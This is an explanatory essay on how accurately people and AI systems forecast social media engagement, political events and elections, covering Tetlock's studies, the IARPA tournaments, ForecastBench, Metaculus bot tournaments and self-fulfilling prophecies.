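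In *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026) predicted the logarithm of a weighted count of reactions, comments and shares for 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands. Knowing only which brand had posted was enough for an R² of 0.69. Adding other information, including the text and images, raised this to 0.82 in their best model, removing about two-fifths of the remaining error. Content may therefore matter more than the 2016 study suggests, at least for telling apart the routine posts of similar companies.

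Language models have done less well at predicting how discussions grow. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) found that they did worse than a model that combines content with the timing and structure of early replies, and concluded that understanding language is not enough to predict popularity. Observing the early stages of spread helps, but forecasts still fail in some cases. In *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, Wu, Sugano and colleagues (2026) forecast the structure of cascades on X to within 20% in 51–72% of cases after seeing less than 30% of a cascade, and in over 80% of cases after seeing 50–60% of it.

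Other recent work predicts how much viewers will like a video instead of how many will see it. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 90,000 Snapchat videos that includes the average fraction of each video that people watched. Each average covers more than 2,000 viewers, which removes most of the chance variation between individuals, so it is probably easier to predict than the number of shares.

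None of these studies repeats the 2016 task, so none shows an improvement on its R² of 0.48. A fair test would give a current model the full text and images of new posts and each poster's record, then score its predictions of the actual number of reshares on later posts. Even then, the comparison would not be exact, because the platforms have changed. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026), which predicts the shape of a post's growth on X but not its final size, warns that every revision of X's recommendation algorithm may change the patterns it found. Outsiders usually learn of a revision only from its effects, while the company can test it on some users first.

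## How accurate are human forecasts of politics?

Researchers can test a model of retweets on hundreds of millions of posts, but a particular election, coup or peace deal happens only once. Governments and newspapers therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began to collect predictions that he could check, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

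### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Tetlock's project ran for almost 20 years and gathered about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave (2007). *Expert Political judgment* (Collins) describes the usual format. Each expert saw three possible outcomes and divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

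The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The experts also did worse than more complex statistical models but better than non-experts, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which is all many readers have remembered. The study found that experts struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating past rates of change when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but it did not find that their forecasts were worthless. Failing to beat past rates of change is also quite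 different from failing to beat chance, because extrapolating those rates works only if politics is partly predictable, and does well when governments, policies and growth rates tend to persist.

Forecasters with real knowledge can also score near chance if they are overconfident. Suppose an expert's favourite among three outcomes turns out right half the time, when guessing would be right a third of the time. If the expert gives the favourite a 50% probability and the others 25% each, the squared errors for the three outcomes add up to 0.63 on average. Giving each outcome a third scores 0.67, so the expert beats chance. If the expert instead gives the favourite 90% and the others 5% each, the average rises to 0.87, much worse than chance.

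Overconfidence may help explain the study's best-known finding, that accuracy varied with how experts think. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and judge each case separately. An economist who expects every government intervention to fail is a hedgehog. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the hedgehogs did worse than chance and the foxes a little better. The average for all experts doesn't reflect this difference, and it leaves open how well people could do if they were selected and trained for accuracy.

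### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for a large test of human forecasting. According to *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023), its four yearly tournaments drew over 20,000 forecasters in five university groups, who made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year, which it did not.

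The winning group was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It randomly assigned some people to a tutorial in probability that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. It also randomly assigned some to teams whose members could challenge one another's forecasts online. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work together the next year.

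*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) reports how accurate the forecasts were 30 days before each question was settled. The table gives average Brier scores for individuals, where lower is better. Each row compares two groups on the same questions, but the questions differ between rows.

| Comparison | Brier score of the first group | Brier score of the second group |
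|---|---|---|
| Working alone: untrained, then trained | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| In teams: untrained, then trained | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Untrained: alone, then in teams | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Trained: alone, then in teams | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary trained teams, then superforecasters | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The status quo changed in about 20% of the questions that superforecasters answered. A person who knew this in advance and always answered 20% would have scored 0.16. Untrained people working alone scored 0.19, so they did worse than a simple rule, much as the experts had in the earlier study. Superforecasters had half that rule's error, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.5.

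Talent explains only part of the superforecasters' lead. They earned their places rather than being randomly assigned, and they then worked in teams with other top forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25–40% and from training at 8–12%. Superforecasters have since become the usual benchmark for AI systems. According to Harford, the best of these systems scored about the same as superforecasters by October 2026.

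Averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy further. Suppose that three people give an event chances of 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, or 0.34 on average, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. This always works in the same direction, because

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

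The average forecast therefore never does worse than the average forecaster, though it can do worse than the best one. Researchers who have people's past scores can also give more weight to those with better records. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, find that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Prediction markets and more elaborate ways of combining forecasts also reduce systematic errors and make better use of what different people know.

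### Bias, information and noise

The same distinction can explain why one group of forecasters does better than another. Satopää and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a forecaster gives the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The expected Brier scores below follow from their example.

| The forecaster's situation | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
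| Also knows the first toss (more information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The forecasters in the second and fourth rows give the same answers equally often, but only one of them varies those answers with something that affects the result.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all past and future signals that bear on the event, which happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that quantity, Z. The model then defines

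- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Z* has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything). Researchers cannot separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but they can estimate the typical amount of each from many people's forecasts of many events.

Superforecasters' forecasts had less noise than those of untrained people working alone (0.28 against 1.02) and more information (0.60 against 0.32). The untrained group expected too much change, with a bias of 0.36, while the superforecasters' bias was close to zero. The effect of changing one quantity depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged the results over all six orders in which the three could change. On average, about half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, a third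 from less bias and the rest from more information, so they seem to owe more to consistency than to unusual insight into the news. The probability training was meant to reduce bias, but nearly all its benefit came from reducing noise.

These shares are approximate. The published estimates imply a Brier score of about 0.25 for the untrained group, but its actual score was 0.19, so the model does not fit the data closely. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated noise may include systematic errors missing from the model, though they found similar results across different groups and in simulated data.

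Even so, the results suggest a different interpretation of the low scores in the 2005 study. Bias and noise are forms of learning error, since a forecaster with the same information could avoid them. In the model, they account for about four-fifths of the error in forecasts by untrained people working alone. If Tetlock's experts were similar, their scores are better evidence about human judgement than about how predictable politics is. However, the experts were different people answering different questions, often about events several years away, and the model does not show how much noise their forecasts contained.

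The model also does not measure the highest accuracy that forecasters could reach. The superforecasters had an information score of 0.60, and the missing 0.40 includes both facts that a better-informed person could have had and signals that did not yet exist. Their Brier score of 0.08 shows only that the best possible score on those questions, a month ahead, is 0.08 or lower.

### From the last few weeks to 25 years

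The advantages of training, teams and superforecasters all shrank over the last 60 days before an answer was known, as one would expect if late news makes the answer obvious to nearly everyone. However far off the event was, teams helped mainly by reducing noise. They also reduced bias, more so when the event was far off, and added more information as it approached.

About ten days before the end, superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they underestimated the chance of a late surprise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% will get a slightly better score 95% of the time. The expected score is worse, at 0.0495 instead of 0.0475, but small, frequent gains may tempt someone who wants to come first.

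The tournaments mostly covered events less than a year away. To study much longer periods, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group did the same for changes to particular borders. The researchers counted people as specialists if they worked on the topic. They also scored two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always predicts the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

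| Topic and years ahead | No change | True rate of change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

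At 25 years, the nuclear weapons specialists' error was still only half that of the second rule. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), reports that these specialists' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. For borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no advantage.

The reply adopts an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that long-range forecasts work where causes are regular. For example, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, but borders move for many different reasons. Expertise should help most where there is a real pattern that isn't obvious to everyone.

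The evidence is thin, however. Only three of the listed countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Specialists gave these countries chances of 71–75% on average over 25 years, and non-specialists gave them 51–54%. Both groups also gave Iran about an even chance, and it did not become a nuclear power. Participants judged about one country a minute, on a scale with no options between 0% and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero.

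Researchers can also score forecasts only against the one history that happened. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-specialists put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had, so it is unclear whether they judged the risk correctly or the world was lucky.

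### Social scientists against simple statistics

Social scientists might forecast gradual trends better than coups or wars, because they have studied the causes of such trends for decades. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) tested their forecasts of 12 monthly American statistics, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and measures of racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received about three years of past data and predicted the next 12 months. Six months later, 120 teams made new or updated predictions for the remaining six months.

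The researchers compared the teams of scientists with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds typical past changes) and a straight trend line. The scientists did significantly better than all three methods on only one of the 12 statistics in the first round and five in the second. In the first round, they did no better than 802 members of the public on eight of the 12.

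Beating all three methods is a demanding test, because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best for a given statistic. The scientists did better than the average of the three on three statistics in the first round and seven in the second. Still, when a simple method forecasts as well as a specialist, this suggests that much of the specialist's knowledge does not improve the forecast.

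About half of the teams used no statistical model and relied on theory or intuition. In the first round, those teams were not significantly more accurate than the public, while teams that modelled past data were. Simpler models did better than complex ones, as in many of the studies of rearrest, and teams that had published on a topic did better than others. Only one of the first round's winning teams won again in the second, so there was little sign of a group like the superforecasters.

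The pandemic had just begun when the first round started, which made the task unusually hard. First-round forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the following six. Several trends had jumped when the pandemic arrived and later moved back towards normal, so later months could be easier to predict. Teams that took part in both rounds predicted the last six months better the second time. Their average error fell from 2.54 to 1.99, on a scale where 1 is the typical monthly change in the earlier data. Grossmann and colleagues attribute this improvement to the new data rather than the shorter time between forecast and outcome, but the two are hard to separate because the teams had both in the second round.

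### Which questions get asked

None of these scores measures how predictable politics is as a whole, because researchers choose the questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that IARPA's organisers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Easy questions, such as whether Norway will build a nuclear weapon, would not have shown which forecasters were skilled. But leaving them out makes politics look less predictable than it is.

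The choice of questions can greatly change a tournament's accuracy scores. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, each with a true chance of 30%, and a perfectly informed forecaster says 30% every time. The expected Brier score is 0.21 and R² is zero. If the organisers add 900 questions with a true chance of 1%, and the forecaster says 1% for those, the expected Brier score falls to 0.03 and R² rises to 0.20, even though the forecaster is no more skilled and the original events are no more predictable.

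In their long-range study, Tetlock and colleagues asked about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance of success, and excluded questions such as who will be president in 25 years. They concede that sceptics can reasonably object to this choice. The standard remedy is to draw questions at random from all those that matter, but nobody knows how to define that set, so they propose that optimists and sceptics take turns choosing questions that the other side will find difficult.

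Questions must also have answers that someone can check. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts are hard to assess because many were vague and the statistics needed to check others may no longer exist. The need for checkable answers favours events with a date and an official announcement over gradual changes, such as a loss of trust between two governments. Tournaments also leave out events that nobody thought to ask about, which may be among the least predictable.

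Even a well-chosen question may not cover what a government needs to know. In a commentary on the long-range study, the political scientist Paul Poast argued that the chance of Iran acquiring nuclear weapons matters less to policymakers than how sanctions or threats would change it. Outside a game such as *Freeciv*, nobody can check what a rejected policy would have done.

### How long it takes to judge an election forecaster

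Tournaments can identify good forecasters because they include many questions, but an American presidential election settles only one question every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how long it would take for a skilled forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners correctly than a pundit who tosses a coin.

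| Forecaster's true accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four elections correctly, or 75%. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has only a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead of someone who guesses by tossing a coin. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 89% in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 85%.

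Results from individual states seem to offer a way out, since each election provides about 50 of them. But polls that underestimate a candidate in one state usually do so in others. If the correlation between any two states' forecasting errors is ρ, and σ² is the variance of a single result, then the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections in N states is

σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ (N × T) + σ²ρ ÷ T

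Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.2, 51 state results provide about as much information as five independent ones.

Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating the model as exactly correct. It would still take 84 years to show from state forecasts that this model was better than The Economist's. These waiting times assume that elections stay the same, but voters and polling methods change, and published forecasts may themselves affect turnout.

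Forecasts of the vote in U.S. presidential elections are very accurate by the standards of social prediction. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the winner's share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and forecasts based on the economy and the governing party's record missed it by 1.0. But when a few thousand votes in a few states can decide the presidency, an error of one point is enough to leave the winner in doubt.

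## Have AI forecasters passed the best humans?

The superforecasters' scores don't show how much better a forecast could be. AI systems offer a way to find out, because they forecast the same kinds of events and have been improving quickly. If the best human scores are close to the predictability ceiling, AI scores should rise to about that level and then stall, even if the systems keep improving at other tasks. If AI scores keep rising past that level, even the best human forecasters were missing something predictable.

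If AI forecasters levelled off near human accuracy, though, the result would be hard to interpret. AI systems learn from text people wrote, and many of them look at prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, so they could level off there because they repeat human judgements. A clear win for AI would be more informative, since it would prove that the ceiling on accuracy is above the human scores.

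### How ForecastBench works

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic figures and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and similar websites and often concern one-off events. For these, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due.

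The superforecasters, 39 of them, answered once, in July 2024. Today's AI systems have answered other questions, so a raw comparison would favour whichever side had the easier ones. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, explains how the main leaderboard corrects for this on market questions:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due

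A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 therefore ranks above one who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05. On the 57 market questions that now have answers, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

The leaderboard's published index can be misleading because it depends partly on how well the market did on the whole pool of questions. The index converts adjusted scores to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the newer questions were harder for the market. Their forecasts were two years old, and their adjusted score had not changed.

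### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values for the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

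AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. The institute was more impressed that Cassi had also passed the superforecasters on market questions, because language models are better suited to looking up statistics than to judging novel events.

A p-value of 0.41 means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they are also compatible with a substantial gap in either direction. On market questions, Dominus reports an adjusted score of −0.0220 for Cassi, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. If the two sets of errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.02 in the humans' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. A gap at either end of that range would be larger than the superforecasters' lead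 over the market.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that the comparison extrapolates from 2024 and becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline.

### Good Judgment's objections

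Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores come from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while the AI systems have had two more years to improve. The objection is serious, because working in teams lowered trained forecasters' Brier scores from 0.19 to 0.14 in the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, an improvement ten times as large as Cassi's lead of 0.005. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not the benefit of arguing with one another.

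Good Judgment also complains in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the two sides never answered the same questions, and says the institute has confirmed this. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had a favourable mix of close and nearly settled questions. Correcting for the mix moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so it does not seem to matter much. But this correction can't account for changes in the accuracy of market prices. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now than it was for the superforecasters, and the adjusted scores are unfair to the AI systems.

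Good Judgment also objects to the market questions. It argues that some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, require little judgement about novel events, and that an AI system might score well by copying the market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

A forecaster who copies the market price and adds nothing to it should score no better than the price. Dominus tested this on all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

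The correction is necessary because, with enough forecasters, some will look good by luck. Dominus estimates that up to 90 entries might have been exactly as accurate as the market. A standard test would wrongly show about two of those 90 beating it. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were the only two entries that passed the uncorrected test. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard.

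The test is in one respect harsher than it sounds, because it compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, while forecasters saw a price that was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077). The newer price is a reasonable standard for the many systems that could look it up. But about a quarter of leaderboard entries scored above the level that copying the older price would have reached.

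ForecastBench's own simple AI models scored 51.5 on the index without the market price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters, who also had the price, scored 75.6.

A second test concerned the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI system only matched the market and that its written reasoning relied on market prices. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they were certain of a rate cut to which market prices gave a probability of just over 90%. A single case proves little, because the most confident forecaster scores best if the event happens, even if that confidence was unjustified.

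If the superforecasters' edge is real, it is possible to beat the market price on these questions, though their error was only about a sixth lower than the market's. The edge would be small if little predictable variation remained, but also if everybody started from the same price and adjusted it cautiously.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of different questions by running regular tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that most claims of parity came from testing bots on already settled questions, and that tests on open questions have not reliably reproduced them.

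Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

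| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no progress over the first four seasons and then almost closed the gap within a year. The change from spring to summer 2026 is far too small to count as further progress (p = 0.784). The best individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Nine of the ten did so in the spring and four in the summer, when professionals held six of the top ten places.

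The intervals also became much narrower between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, although the number of shared questions was nearly the same (93 and 99). Their widths imply that the typical difference between the two teams' scores on a single question fell by more than half. The bots now seem to be about as accurate as the professionals on average, and their answers to individual questions seem much closer to the professionals' than before.

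Agreement between AI and human forecasters is weaker evidence that both are near a ceiling than it would be if they were independent. Both read the same news, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research. De Neufville, a forecaster, works with Preseen, a company that makes bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

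Adding more bots does not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Averaging cannot remove the errors that weak forecasters share. Results also varied by question type. In the spring, Metaculus found that the bot team was behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on numerical ones, though only 21 questions were numerical.

People and bots also compete on a single leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that humans came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and an AI came third. The summer Cup was the first won by an AI, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck plays some part in who wins a contest of this length, and each new bot that enters makes it more likely that a bot will win by luck. De Neufville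 compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. The ten-against-ten comparison, which is better evidence, shows a tie.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who studied leakage in machine-learning research, had predicted something like this tie. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They thought this held particularly for teams of humans, and especially for teams using "simple automated tools".

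They based this on the argument that geopolitical events have a high irreducible error, meaning error that nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They think people already forecast about as well as this error allows. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people make good use of the information they have, because it is about chance in the world.

To refute the prediction, an AI system would have to beat, not just match, a team of trained people who had simple tools of their own. Both sides would have to answer the same geopolitical questions at the same time, and the margin would have to be large enough to matter. No published comparison has yet met all these conditions. ForecastBench's superforecasters worked mostly alone and on other questions, and the Metaculus tournaments mix geopolitics with business, science and sport.

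Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a margin would be meaningful, and they concede that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A bot lead of 18 to 20 points, the size of the professionals' lead in the first half of 2025, would surely qualify. A small lead would be open to dispute and hard to detect. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring 2026, a tournament needs about 100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points, about 650 for a lead of two points and about 2,600 for a lead of one.

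*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, argues that events are already falsifying the prediction, since language models had overtaken the typical member of the public and were on course to match superforecasters by mid-2027. They seem to have matched them about a year earlier than that. But the prediction was about trained people, and it would still hold if AI only matched them.

The essay makes a better argument from the history of protein research. Scientists' methods for predicting the shapes of proteins stalled at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that human performance can stall far below the highest achievable accuracy. The comparison with elections is limited, however. A given protein usually folds into the same shape, which was good reason to expect that accurate prediction was possible, but nobody can rerun an election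 to check whether the result would repeat.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Nearly all these scores come from questions about whether something will happen. Conditional questions ask how likely an event would be if something else happened, such as the chance of a stock market crash *if* the Democrats won the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand conditions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

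Even a perfect conditional forecast may not isolate the effect of a policy, as in the earlier example of the Democrats and a weak economy. One remedy is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the other important conditions, so that comparisons can hold them fixed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar. No study has measured how well this approach works, although replays of *Freeciv* could provide a first test.

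### The speed of AI progress

Forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI itself. Alexander's example is from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But the errors mostly ran in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A single mistake about the overall pace would produce most of these misses, much as one polling error can affect every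 state, so they should not be counted as independent failures. Some experts therefore doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

If they have one, it counts against the idea that superforecasters are always close to the limit of what can be predicted. Experts with access to much the same public information came closer to the truth, so part of the superforecasters' error was learning error. The comparison relies partly on hindsight, because company leaders who always predict rapid progress will look accurate in any period when progress is rapid.

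Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, largely came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo suggests that extending a trend line works well for computing power and poorly for politics. This is only one forecast, but it suggests that a person can be far ahead of other forecasters in one field and ordinary in another.

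### Plateau or crossing point?

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, makes the case for a plateau. Prediction markets in that study had errors only 3–6% smaller than those of simple statistical models, so perhaps a better forecaster could have added little. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and found that the markets' advantage stayed small even when a strong team met a weak one. But political questions seem to leave more room for improvement. The best forecasts of matches improved on a simple guess by about 0.04 in Brier score, compared with about 0.13 for Metaculus's professionals.

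Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. To guess by how much, he supposes that AI's final lead over people will match some earlier advance. He measures this on a scale where the best AI scored about 30, professionals scored 35 and a perfect score is 100. He then estimates what each possible lead would mean for an event that a market priced at 50% and that later happened.

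| AI's final lead is as large as that of | AI's final score | AI's average forecast | Market's squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| An elite forecasting team over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 12% |
| Chess programs over the world champion | 85 | 62% | 24% |

The last column follows from his forecasts if the AI is well calibrated and such events happen half the time. Alexander calls his conversions napkin mathematics, and nobody knows which comparison, if any, is the right one. Even in the row most favorable to AI, three-quarters of the market's error remains. AI could come to beat every human forecaster and still give very uncertain forecasts on most of the questions that people now consider open.

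The gap between bot and human scores has been near zero for two seasons, which is too little evidence to show whether bots have stopped at the human level or are passing it. It seems more likely that they are passing it, because both bots and humans still make avoidable errors. Estimates from the earlier tournaments attribute some noise even to superforecasters, and de Neufville points out that bots still cannot read some web pages that people can, which engineers can fix. A plateau would become the better explanation if the teams stayed within a point or two of each other for several more seasons while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks. Even then, it would apply only to events a few months away, since the tournaments cover little else.

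## Can a prediction change the outcome it predicts?

Tournament organisers score forecasts as if the forecasts had no effect on events. This is usually a safe assumption, but some predictions change what people do. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) includes a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail, and its depositors rush to withdraw their savings. No bank can repay everyone at once, so this one fails within two days.

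Merton, a sociologist, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In his example, a false rumor that a bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. He called a prediction that makes itself false a "suicidal prophecy", though most people now call it self-defeating. If an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. A forecast of a severe epidemic may lead a government to close schools and so prevent the epidemic. The forecast may then look like a mistake, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) note in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Both kinds of prediction are called reflexive because they change the outcomes they are about.

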